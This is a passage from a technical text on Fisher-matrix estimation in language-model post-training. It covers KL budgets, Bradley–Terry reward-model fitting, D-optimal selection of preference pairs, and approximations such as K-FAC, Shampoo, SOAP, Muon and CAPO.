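The exact next-token formula avoids most of this problem. At every position in the old responses, the code can compute the current policy's probabilities for all possible next tokens, so the token itself needs no ratio. Only the preceding text still comes from the rollout policy. The unweighted average of the Fisher matrices at these positions measures how much an update changes the policy on that text. This is usually close enough when the two policies differ only slightly, and it may be what the developer wants to limit.

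### The number of samples

An average of $N$ outer products has rank at most $N$. A Fisher matrix estimated from 1,000 response scores therefore has rank at most 1,000, even in a model with billions of parameters, and the estimated KL is zero for any update orthogonal to all of those scores. Using a separate outer product for each token position raises the limit, but even a batch of a million tokens gives a rank far below the number of parameters.

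The low rank has one computational advantage. Instead of inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter, the code can solve a system with one row per sample. In a second variant of ISOPO, Abrahamsen stacks the responses' scores for one layer into a matrix $J$ and computes the update as

$$\Delta = J^\top(JJ^\top + cI)^{-1}A$$

where $A$ is the vector of advantages and $c$ sets the damping. The update is always a combination of the sampled scores. With no damping and linearly independent scores, it changes each sampled response's log-probability exactly in proportion to its advantage, including whatever part of the advantage is noise.

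Estimating the KL of a step is much easier than estimating the best direction. For a fixed step $\Delta$, it requires only the average of $(s^\top\Delta)^2$, a single number. If $s^\top\Delta$ is roughly normal, 1,000 responses give this average to within about 4.5%, regardless of how many parameters the model has. Estimating the KL is harder when the step is chosen using the same samples, because the step then depends on the errors in the estimated matrix.

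As an artificial example, suppose the true Fisher matrix is the identity, the model has a million parameters, and the code estimates the matrix from 1,000 independent scores. Along a combination of those scores, the estimated curvature is about 1,000 instead of 1, so the formula for the KL budget would make the step about 32 times too short. Real Fisher matrices are far from the identity and the error is probably smaller, but its size is hard to know in advance. With more samples than parameters, the bias goes the other way, because the inverse is too large in directions where the sample underestimates the curvature, and the step uses more KL than predicted. Measuring the KL of the finished step on fresh responses detects either error.

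### Choosing an estimate

The table applies to supervised training and to policies. Its rows on recorded labels also apply to the recorded preferences used to train a reward model.

| Source of samples | What the average estimates | When it is acceptable | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All next-token probabilities, at positions in the current policy's own text | $F$, with no noise from drawing the next token | For KL budgets, if the prompts are representative | Predicted and measured KL agree on the batch but not on new prompts |
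| One output per context, drawn from the current policy | $F$, unbiased but noisy | For the KL of a fixed step; for a direction only with damping | Repeated draws give very different matrices, especially for a confident model |
| Recorded labels | The empirical Fisher | For ranking parameters, or where the model's probabilities match the data | Steps grow as the model fits its training data |
| Recorded labels, rescaled by the squared logit gradient | The improved empirical Fisher | For the direction of a supervised update | The ratio of measured to predicted KL changes during training |
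| Adam's running average in policy optimisation | A mean of squared, advantage-weighted batch gradients | For Adam's own update, not for KL in nats | The values change with the scale of the rewards and ignore groups with equal rewards |
| Truncated or low-temperature samples, scored with the full policy | A second moment that neglects rare outputs | If the neglected outputs have little probability and the update leaves them rare | The mean score is not zero; measured KL exceeds the prediction when rare outputs become likelier |
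| Greedy outputs | One outer product per context | Not for KL budgets | Steps with zero predicted KL change the probabilities |
| An older policy's responses, without weights | A second moment under the old policy | After very small updates | The error grows with each update on the same batch |
| An older policy's responses, with importance ratios | $F$, if the old policy can produce every response | While the KL per response is well below 1 nat | A few responses carry most of the total weight |

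## Fitting the reward model

Computing an exact Fisher matrix takes less computation for the reward model than for any other part of the pipeline, because each of the reward model's outputs is a choice between two responses. The inverse of this matrix approximates the uncertainty of the fitted rewards, so it can help a developer decide which comparisons to pay for.

### The loss and its gradient

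Let $r_w(x,y)$ be the reward that a model with parameters $w$ gives to response $y$, and suppose a person preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. The Bradley–Terry model gives this choice the probability

$$p = \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = r_w(x,y^+) - r_w(x,y^-)$$

and the loss is $-\ln p$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Since the derivative of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the gradient of the loss is

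$$\nabla_w(-\ln p) = -(1-p)\,d, \qquad d = \nabla_w r_w(x,y^+) - \nabla_w r_w(x,y^-)$$

A gradient step widens the gap between the two responses' rewards in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the reward model gave to the preferred response. A pair with $p = 0.99$ has a fiftieth of the influence of a pair with $p = 0.5$.

### The two matrices

The score of the observed choice is $(1-p)d$. The opposite choice has probability $1-p$ and score $-pd$. Averaging the outer products over both choices gives the pair's Fisher matrix:

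$$p(1-p)^2dd^\top + (1-p)p^2dd^\top = p(1-p)\,dd^\top$$

The empirical Fisher uses only the recorded choice, so its contribution is $(1-p)^2dd^\top$. The two matrices differ only in the weight on $dd^\top$. The last two columns of the table show how much dividing the gradient by each matrix would change the reward difference $m$, with this pair as the only data and a learning rate of 1.

| Probability of the observed choice | Fisher weight | Empirical weight | Change in $m$, Fisher | Change in $m$, empirical |
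|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 100 | 1.01 |

On a well-fitted pair ($p = 0.99$), the empirical Fisher adds 100 to a reward difference $m$ that is already 4.6. The Fisher matrix instead takes its very large step on a badly misfitted pair ($p = 0.01$), because the predicted probability hardly responds to the reward there. That step would be harmful if the label were wrong, which is a reason to use damping or a KL budget. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the Fisher step changes $m$ by 1.42 at $p = 0.01$ or $p = 0.99$, and by 0.28 at $p = 0.5$.

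In a batch, pairs share parameters and their matrices add up. Pairs that the model fits poorly then dominate the empirical Fisher, which shortens steps in the directions associated with those pairs and lengthens them where the model already fits well. The Fisher matrix, by contrast, gives a confident prediction the same weight whether it was right or wrong.

Software that has a separate gradient $g$ for each pair can compute the Fisher matrix with no extra backward pass, by multiplying $gg^\top$ by $p/(1-p)$.

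### Rewards that are linear in fixed features

The Hessian of the loss for one pair is

$$p(1-p)\,dd^\top - (1-p)\big(\nabla^2 r_w(x,y^+) - \nabla^2 r_w(x,y^-)\big)$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r_w(x,y) = w^\top f(x,y)$, its second derivatives are zero and the Hessian equals the Fisher matrix. This holds whatever the labels are, because reversing a label turns $p$ into $1-p$ and $d$ into $-d$, which leaves $p(1-p)dd^\top$ unchanged. Natural gradient descent is then the same as Newton's method, and the developer can use a guess at $p$ to compute the information in a comparison before anyone has judged it.

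The same is true of the last layer of a neural reward model if the layers below it stay frozen. When all layers train, the second term returns, as in supervised fine-tuning.

### Calibration

The two matrices agree on average if the reward model is calibrated, although a confident model needs a large batch for this, because most of the empirical total comes from rare dissenting labels. If the model predicts the first response with probability $s$ and people choose it with probability $q$, the average empirical weight exceeds the Fisher weight by

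$$q(1-s)^2 + (1-q)s^2 - s(1-s) = (q-s)(1-2s)$$

The difference is zero if the model is calibrated ($q = s$) or predicts $s = 0.5$. If people choose the first response 75% of the time and the model predicts 0.95, the Fisher weight is 0.0475 and the average empirical weight is 0.23, almost five times as large. If people choose it 95% of the time and the model predicts 0.75, the Fisher weight is 0.19 and the average empirical weight is 0.09, which is too small.

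For the whole matrices to agree, the model must be calibrated for each kind of difference $d$, not just on average. A model might be overconfident about length and underconfident about tone, and the two errors could cancel in a calibration plot. A closely related problem arises when language models stand in for human labellers. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that such a judge can be calibrated on a reference set while its errors still correlate with particular reward features. Selecting informative pairs can make this worse because it changes the mix of comparisons, so the errors may no longer cancel.

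### Noisy labels and repeated passes

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are not ground truth and that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The Bradley–Terry model relies on this disagreement to set the size of the rewards. A 75–25 split means a reward difference of 1.10, and a 95–5 split means 2.94. But random mistakes distort the fit. If 10% of labels flip, the 95–5 split becomes 86–14 and the fitted difference shrinks from 2.94 to 1.82.

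Moderate random noise seems to do limited damage to the ranking of responses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), the average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random corruption, and the decline accelerated at 75%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless values. The scaling trend persisted but fitted the data slightly less well, perhaps because averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Neither result shows that reward differences keep their correct size, which matters once a policy trains on them.

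Repeated passes over noisy labels can be more harmful than the noise itself. A model flexible enough to fit every label can always reduce its loss by widening the reward differences, so no finite rewards minimize the loss. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) identifies predicted probabilities converging to 1 as a common failure and adds a KL term to the loss to prevent it. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) warns of overfitting to annotation noise in subjective tasks such as role-playing dialogue. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that even a single pass caused overfitting if they shuffled the pairs from each ranking into one dataset, because each response then appeared in several updates. They avoided this by keeping all the pairs for a prompt in the same batch.

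Suppose people split 75–25 on every pair and, after repeated passes over the data, the model gives each recorded label a probability of 0.95. The Fisher weight is 0.0475. The empirical weight is 0.0025 on the recorded labels, but it averages 0.34 on fresh labels for the same pairs, because a fresh label contradicts the recorded one 37.5% of the time. A developer can use this gap to test for memorisation.

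### The zero point and the scale of the reward

Adding a constant $c(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to a prompt leaves every difference $m$, and therefore the loss, unchanged. If a parameter only shifts these rewards equally, the derivatives of the two rewards with respect to it cancel in $d$, so its row and column in $F$ are zero and $F$ has no inverse. The simplest example is a bias in the model's last layer, which shifts every reward by the same amount. If the model is flexible enough to represent a separate constant for each prompt, comparisons within prompts leave those constants undetermined too.

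Like the singularity that comes from raising all of a policy's logits equally, this one is harmless for fitting. But if a response to one prompt gets a reward of 3 and a response to another gets 1, the rewards don't show which response is better. A prompt-specific baseline protects the policy gradient from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards. GRPO's group average removes this constant exactly, whereas a PPO critic has to learn it. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the overall zero point by shifting the rewards so that the contractors' example answers averaged zero.

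The constant also disappears from the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty. For a penalty weight $\beta$, Du and colleagues give this policy as

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ multiplies every response's probability equally, so normalisation cancels it. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) explains that the same cancellation lets direct preference optimisation (DPO) train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

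The scale of the reward does not cancel, because the formula depends on the ratio $r/\beta$. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and people prefer the first 75% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, a calibrated reward model leads to an optimal policy that chooses the first response 90% of the time. An overconfident reward model that predicts 95% leads to a policy that chooses it 99.7% of the time, as if the developer had divided $\beta$ by 2.7. A value of $\beta$ that worked with one reward model may be wrong for another, even if both rank all responses identically. GRPO avoids part of this problem by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, but the strength of its penalty then depends on the spread of each group's rewards.

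### Which differences the comparisons determine

For a reward that is linear in fixed features, the covariance of the fitted parameters is approximately the inverse of the total Fisher matrix, $F = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)d_id_i^\top$. The standard error of the predicted reward difference between two new responses is then about $\sqrt{u^\top F^{-1}u}$, where $u$ is their feature difference. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) prove a finite-sample version, in which a constant times the inverse of a regularised Fisher matrix bounds the mean squared error under mild conditions.

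The choice of pairs therefore fixes what the reward model can know. Suppose a reward depends on accuracy and length, and in 400 near-tied pairs one response is always better by one unit of accuracy and longer by one unit of length. Each $d$ is (1, 1), so

$$F = 400\times 0.25\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The data determine the sum of the two coefficients with a standard error of 0.1, but not how that sum is split between accuracy and length. Another 400 pairs of the same kind wouldn't determine the split either. Adding 16 near-tied pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter, with $d = (1, -1)$, reduces the standard error of the difference between the coefficients from infinity to 0.5.

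A ranking contains less information than its number of pairs suggests. Ranking nine responses gives 36 pairs, but their feature differences span at most eight dimensions, and the judgements are not independent. Suppose the nine responses are equally good and a person ranks them by picking the best, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on, with each choice following the softmax version of the Bradley–Terry model. The ranking then contains about a third of the Fisher information in 36 independent comparisons.

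### When the policy moves away

Most of the comparisons usually come from the model that training starts from. If that model produces one kind of response 1% of the time, about 198 of 10,000 random pairs contrast it with another kind. If each kind wins about half of these contrasts, the estimated reward difference has a standard error of about 0.14. Policy optimisation may raise the share of this response to 50%. Collecting 10,000 new pairs from the changed policy would give about 5,000 contrasts and a standard error of 0.03, but the old data still contain only 198. For a response that started at one in 100,000, the original 10,000 pairs would probably contain no examples, so the reward model would have to extrapolate from other responses.

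Du and colleagues express the cost of this mismatch in terms of the policy. They consider the KL divergence, multiplied by $\beta$, between the optimal policy for the fitted rewards and the one for the true rewards. With many comparisons and a correctly specified reward, the expected value of this loss is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}\big(GF^{-1}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and $G$ is the covariance of the response features under the optimal policy, divided by $\beta$. The comparisons fix $F$, while $G$ follows the policy. In the example with accuracy and length, $F$ is 25 times larger in the direction (1, 1) than in the direction (1, −1), even after the 16 extra pairs. If the policy's responses stop varying along the first direction and start varying equally widely along the second, the expected loss rises by a factor of 25. This is a calculation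 about small errors, and the experiments do not follow a policy as it drifts.

Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, recount a similar result for imitation learning. When a learner is trained on an expert's situations, its errors can grow with the square of the episode's length, whereas labels on the learner's own situations reduce this to linear growth. For reward models, the corresponding remedy is to collect new comparisons from the current policy. These should compare its responses with each other, because a comparison in which a new response beats an old one by 4 in reward has a weight of only 0.018, a fourteenth of the weight when the rewards are equal. Without fresh labels, the policy can move towards responses with mistakenly high rewards, which is one source of reward over-optimisation.

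### Choosing pairs by the determinant

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the Fisher matrix to decide which pairs to label. They take the outputs of the reward model's last hidden layer as features, predict $\hat p_i$ with the current model, and look for the set $\mathcal C$ of pairs that maximises

$$\det\sum_{i\in\mathcal C}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,d_id_i^\top$$

Statisticians call this a D-optimal design. The volume of the confidence region for the parameters is inversely proportional to the square root of this determinant. If the information is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the determinant is 100. Adding 10 to the first raises the determinant to 110, while adding 10 to the second raises it to 1,100, so the criterion favours differences in directions the data cover poorly. A "past-aware" version includes the pairs labelled in earlier rounds.

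The criterion takes into account how much a pair's features differ as well as how close the pair is to a tie. With a single feature, a near-tie is a pair whose feature values hardly differ, so it gives little information about the feature's coefficient. The information, $d^2p(1-p)$, is greatest when the predicted probability is about 92%. With many features, a pair can be nearly tied yet very different in content, and such pairs score well.

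Trying every possible set of pairs is infeasible, so Shen and colleagues linearise the problem. They start with all candidates included and keep the pairs with the largest derivative of the determinant. Up to a common factor, this derivative is $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,d_i^\top M^{-1}d_i$ for pair $i$, where $M$ is the Fisher matrix of the whole pool. This method is fast, but it scores each pair separately, so it may select two that are nearly identical.

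They tested it on two Anthropic datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. The reward model was a small network on fixed text embeddings. In each round, they used one method to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, then retrained the network on all the labels so far. The eight methods included choosing the most uncertain pairs (entropy), choosing the pairs with the largest predicted reward gaps, maximizing the determinant without the factor $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, and BatchBALD, a Bayesian method. On held-out prompts, reward models trained with either D-optimal version ranked responses more accurately and picked better ones out of 500 than those trained with the other methods, and their results varied less across five random seeds. Smaller batches, with more frequent retraining, worked better.

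The labels came from existing "golden" reward models, not people, so the experiments did not test the effect of human inconsistency. They also did not include training a policy on the resulting rewards. The use of golden models as labellers matters most for another finding, that comparing responses to different prompts usually improves efficiency. Such comparisons can determine how the reward's zero point differs between prompts. But if a golden model learned only from comparisons within prompts, human judgements never fixed its zero points, and the new model may be learning arbitrary constants.

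### Later tests and rival criteria

Du and colleagues compared both D-optimal versions with other methods on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Each method selected pairs for one of 17 language model judges to label, and the final fit also used a smaller set of human labels. Their own method, NAOD, discounts information that the judge's bias could explain and weights the rest by its effect on the policy. They measured regret as the policy loss described above, relative to a reward model fitted to separate human data.

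| How the method selects pairs | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on held-out human choices |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| D-optimal, past-aware | 2.46 | 58.19% |
| Weighted by effect on the policy, without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

D-optimal selection halved the regret compared with random selection but did not improve accuracy. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher reward, while the policy also depends on how much higher it is. Weighting information by its effect on the policy, with no other change, did slightly worse than using the unweighted determinant.

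Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal designs consider how uncertain a reward difference is but not whether its sign is already clear. If the confidence interval for a difference runs from 1 to 5, the first response is better, and further labels to establish that would be wasted. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is much narrower but leaves the preference open. They divide the uncertainty of each difference by the size of the difference and try to reduce the largest ratio, which directs labels towards near-ties. They report better sample efficiency than existing methods. Their criterion suits a developer who needs only the ranking. With a KL penalty, a difference of 1 leads to a very different policy from a difference of 5, so the interval from 1 to 5 would still be worth narrowing.

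Other experiments favour pairs with large quality gaps. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses with 30 language models, had another model judge the selected pairs, and trained reward models on the results. Reward models trained on random pairs scored 0.568 on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Those trained on pairs with the most uncertain outcome scored 0.587, and those trained on pairs with the largest plausible quality gap scored 0.629. The gain from uncertain pairs over random ones fell just short of the team's threshold for significance. The team suggests that large gaps provide a less noisy training signal. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures information correctly if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labels, but a judge may decide near-ties by something other than quality, such as style. The experiment did not test D-optimal selection.

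The best selection method may also depend on the amount of noise. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated the ranking of items such as student essays. Choosing the most uncertain pairs recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise, while a rule designed to separate the items' estimated qualities did better at the highest noise levels. Selecting by entropy did far worse than random selection in the Chatbot Arena experiment, so results from ranking a fixed set of items may not apply to reward models, which must generalise to new responses.

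The benefit of active selection also has to justify its computation. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random pairs with a method based on entropy and reward gaps, while training policies of up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on their own responses. The active method gave no consistent gain in win rate and took about 20 times as long per round of labelling and training, though it did prevent some collapses in general ability with Gemma 2B, the most fragile model. They think a policy's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to teach it well. D-optimal selection from stored features needs much less computation than their method, but none of these studies tested whether its advantage holds when people supply the labels and a full policy optimisation run follows.

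## Approximating the natural gradient in a large language model

The natural gradient requires the inverse of the Fisher matrix, which is far too big to store for a large language model. With 7 billion parameters, the matrix has about $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries. They would fill 98 million terabytes at two bytes each, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model itself. Training code can multiply the matrix by a single vector without forming it, which is enough to predict the KL divergence of a given step. Finding the best step is harder because it requires solving $F\Delta = g$. Ten iterations of conjugate gradients, the method used in TRPO, would take about as much compute as ten gradients on the same data.

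Methods that need less computation simplify the Fisher matrix, restrict it to the model's last layer, or replace it with a matrix that has one row per sampled response instead of one per parameter.

### Diagonal scaling

The simplest approximation keeps only the diagonal of $F$, which has one entry per parameter. The approximate natural gradient is then the ordinary gradient with each component divided by the matching diagonal entry. This ignores how the effects of two parameters can add up or cancel.

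Sohl-Dickstein's two-parameter example shows how much this can matter. Suppose again that the reward rises at the same rate with both parameters, every method is given the exact Fisher matrix, and each rescales its step to a KL budget of 0.01 nats.

| Step | Predicted gain in reward |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.084 |
| Gradient divided by the square root of the diagonal | 0.24 |
| Gradient divided by the diagonal | 0.39 |
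| Gradient multiplied by $F^{-1/2}$ | 2.2 |
| Natural gradient, $F^{-1}g$ | 3.4 |

Adam also divides by a square root, but the average it stores comes from batch gradients of the training objective and is not the Fisher diagonal. In this example, ignoring correlations reduces the gain much more than taking the square root does. The matrix is unusually far from diagonal, so the example doesn't show how much a diagonal method typically loses.

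### Kronecker factors

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Martens developed with Roger Grosse in 2015, keeps some of the correlations within each layer. Take a layer that multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, and let $b$ be the derivative of an output's log-probability with respect to the product $Wa$. The score of the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $b_ia_j$. For two weights in positions $(i,j)$ and $(k,l)$, the Fisher entry is therefore $\mathbb{E}[b_ib_k\,a_ja_l]$, which K-FAC replaces with a product of two averages:

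$$\mathbb{E}[b_ib_k\,a_ja_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[b_ib_k]\;\mathbb{E}[a_ja_l]$$

The code then only needs the matrices $C_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}[bb^\top]$ and $C_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$. If $G$ is the layer's gradient, arranged as a matrix like $W$, the approximate natural gradient is

$$C_{\text{out}}^{-1}\,G\,C_{\text{in}}^{-1}$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact Fisher block has $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries, while the two factors together have 34 million. The code inverts two matrices with 4,096 rows each instead of one with 16.8 million rows. In practice, the code adds a multiple of the identity to each factor before inverting it, which isn't quite the same as adding a multiple of the identity to the whole block.

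K-FAC ignores correlations between layers, and the product of averages is exact only if the size of the inputs is unrelated to the size of the derivatives. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with input $a$ and derivative $b$. At half the positions in the text, the model is certain of the next token, so $b^2 = 0$, and $a^2 = 4$. At the other half, $a^2$ and $b^2$ are both 1. The Fisher value is 0.5, but K-FAC gives 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, which would make the step 2.5 times too short. The errors in real models seem to be smaller. Yu, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP*, measured a relative error of 15–20% while pretraining GPT-2 models. They used gradients at recorded labels, so their measurement tests the factorisation but not how close the result is to $F$. K-FAC estimates $F$ itself only if the derivatives $b$ are computed for outputs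 drawn from the model.

Layers with very many outputs are a separate problem. For a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, the output-side factor of the last layer has 23 billion entries, almost three times the number of parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model. Implementations have to drop such factors, split them into blocks or treat the layer differently.

*Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* shows that K-FAC is practical for fine-tuning. GeoSD trains a student model to match a teacher, which is the same model with access to a worked solution. It penalises movement away from a recent checkpoint and replaces the AdamW step with a damped K-FAC step. With 8 billion parameters, GeoSD takes 1.1 times as long as ordinary self-distillation and needs 21% more memory in total, or 8% more on the machines that do the training. These figures include the overhead of the checkpoint as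 well as K-FAC. The K-FAC step reuses the normal backward pass, which carries gradients of the distillation loss, so the output-side factor probably depends on how far the student is from its teacher, not just on how sensitive the student's probabilities are.

### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon also treat a layer's gradient as a matrix, but they compute their preconditioners from gradients of the training objective. None of them needs outputs drawn from the model.

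Shampoo adds up two matrices over the training steps, $L = \sum GG^\top$ and $R = \sum G^\top G$, and updates the weights with

$$L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$$

The exponents are easiest to check for a layer with a single weight. $L$ and $R$ are then the same sum of squared gradients, so the update is the gradient divided by the square root of that sum, as in AdaGrad, an older diagonal method. Shampoo therefore extends AdaGrad to correlated weights and keeps the square root, whereas the natural gradient would divide by the matrix itself.

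SOAP computes the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$ every few steps. It rotates the gradient into those directions, runs Adam there and rotates the result back. The rotated gradient should have weaker correlations between its entries, so Adam's diagonal scaling loses less by ignoring them. Yu and colleagues put SOAP's stored state at about 4.5 times AdamW's, and their SOAP runs with a 760-million-parameter model took 2.3 times as long as AdamW. Their variant, which keeps only the input-side factor, reached almost the same loss as SOAP (2.796 against 2.791) with half of SOAP's stored state and took 1.17 times as long as AdamW.

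Muon stores only the running average of the gradient, $M$, and replaces it with $M(M^\top M)^{-1/2}$, which has the same singular vectors but sets every nonzero singular value to 1. If $M$ has singular values of 3 and 0.1, the update is equally large in both directions. Yu and colleagues cite an interpretation of this as a natural gradient step with a square root, under an assumed form of the Fisher matrix. But Muon doesn't measure how the probabilities respond to the weights. If the two parameters in Sohl-Dickstein's example formed a single row of a weight matrix, Muon would change only the length of the gradient, so the predicted gain for 0.01 nats would be 0.084, the same as for the plain gradient.

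| Method | Update | Numbers stored for an $m\times n$ layer | Relation to $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | $M$ divided by the root of average squared gradients | $2mn$ | Resembles a diagonal estimate |
| K-FAC | $C_{\text{out}}^{-1}GC_{\text{in}}^{-1}$ | $m^2+n^2$ for the factors | Estimates $F$ within each layer, given outputs drawn from the model |
| Shampoo | $L^{-1/4}GR^{-1/4}$ | $m^2+n^2$ for the factors | Uses roots of gradient moments |
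| SOAP | Adam in the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$ | $2mn+2m^2+2n^2$ | Uses roots of gradient moments |
| Muon | $M(M^\top M)^{-1/2}$ | $mn$ | No estimate of $F$ |

In policy optimisation, the matrices that Shampoo and SOAP store depend on the scale of the rewards, as Adam's average does, so a developer can't calculate a KL divergence in nats from them.

### Predicting the effect of each token from the last layer

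The last layer of a language model multiplies a vector of features $h$ by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits. The score of a token $y$ with respect to $W$ is $(e_y - p)h^\top$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in the token's place and 0 elsewhere. Melo and colleagues use this formula in CAPO, their method of filtering tokens. For each token in the batch, CAPO computes the last-layer step $\Delta$ that the token alone would cause, using the same Adam rule as the real optimiser. It keeps the token if

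$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top\tilde F\Delta \le \delta_F \quad\text{and}\quad \delta_H \le \tilde g^\top\Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^\top\tilde H\Delta \le \delta_H^{\text{high}}$$

where $\tilde F$, $\tilde g$ and $\tilde H$ are the Fisher matrix, gradient and Hessian for the last layer only. The second condition rejects tokens with too small a predicted gain as well as those with a suspiciously large one.

For example, suppose the next-token probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the product of the learning rate, the advantage and the squared length of $h$ is 0.25 for a plain gradient step. If the second token is sampled, the logits at that position change by 0.25 × (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1), and the predicted KL there is 0.011 nats. If the first is sampled, they change by 0.25 × (0.3, −0.2, −0.1), and the predicted KL is 0.0015 nats. With a limit of 0.005 nats, CAPO would drop the less likely token and keep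 the more likely one. The natural gradient does almost the opposite, because it gives rare good responses more influence than the plain gradient does. CAPO removes steps that are too large without changing the direction of the others.

The last-layer matrices would still have over 100 million rows, but CAPO uses only products such as $\Delta^\top\tilde F\Delta$. Most entries of the vectors in these products are zero if the generating software samples from fewer than 100 tokens at each position. In the experiments, fewer than 10,000 vocabulary entries had nonzero gradients. Like truncated sampling, this shortcut leaves improbable tokens out of the prediction.

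In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment, CAPO needed up to 30 times fewer completions than cautious GRPO. Much of this reduction comes from CAPO's higher learning rate and smaller batches, since ordinary GRPO also learned faster with them until it collapsed. Adding the filter to Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE prevented their collapse too. These results are good evidence that CAPO keeps aggressive training from collapsing, but they do not show that its updates point in a better direction than GRPO's. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested CAPO only at an academic scale and that the thresholds may need tuning for each model and objective.

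Melo and colleagues also prove a guarantee of improvement, but it doesn't cover the experiment. It says that the expected reward rises by at least $\omega - C\sqrt{\delta_F}$, where $\omega$ is a margin in the predicted gain of each accepted step and

$$C = \frac{2\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. GRPO does not discount rewards, so $\gamma = 1$ and $C$ is infinite. Even with $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages of at most 1, $C$ is about 28,000. A KL limit of 0.0001 nats would then require a predicted gain of at least 280, but advantages of this size allow a gain of at most 100. The theorem also refers to the true changes in the objective and the policy, whereas CAPO predicts them from one layer.

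### From a matrix of parameters to a matrix of samples

A batch contains far fewer responses than a model has parameters, and the natural gradient estimated from that batch can take advantage of this. Let $J$ be the matrix whose $N$ rows are the scores of the sampled responses, and $A$ the vector of their advantages. The estimated Fisher matrix is $J^\top J/N$ and the estimated policy gradient is $J^\top A/N$. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

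$$(J^\top J + cI)\,J^\top = J^\top JJ^\top + cJ^\top = J^\top(JJ^\top + cI)$$

For $c > 0$, both matrices in brackets have an inverse. Multiplying by the first inverse on the left and by the second on the right, and then applying both sides to $A$, gives

$$J^\top(JJ^\top + cI)^{-1}A = (J^\top J + cI)^{-1}J^\top A$$

The right-hand side is the damped natural gradient, with damping $c/N$ in the usual units. Computing it requires inverting a matrix with one row per parameter. The left-hand side gives exactly the same result using a matrix with one row per response. For 512 responses and 7 billion parameters, this smaller matrix has 262,144 entries instead of $4.9\times10^{19}$.

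For a small check, take two responses with scores (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), advantages of 1 and −1, and $c = 1$. Then

$$JJ^\top + I = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (JJ^\top + I)^{-1}A = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and the update is 0.5 × (1, 0, 1) − 0.5 × (0, 1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5, 0). Multiplying this vector by the three-by-three matrix $J^\top J + I$ gives (1, −1, 0), which is $J^\top A$, as it should be.

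The left-hand side also has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, a weighted sum of scores, in which the weights are the transformed advantages

$$\tilde A = (JJ^\top + cI)^{-1}A$$

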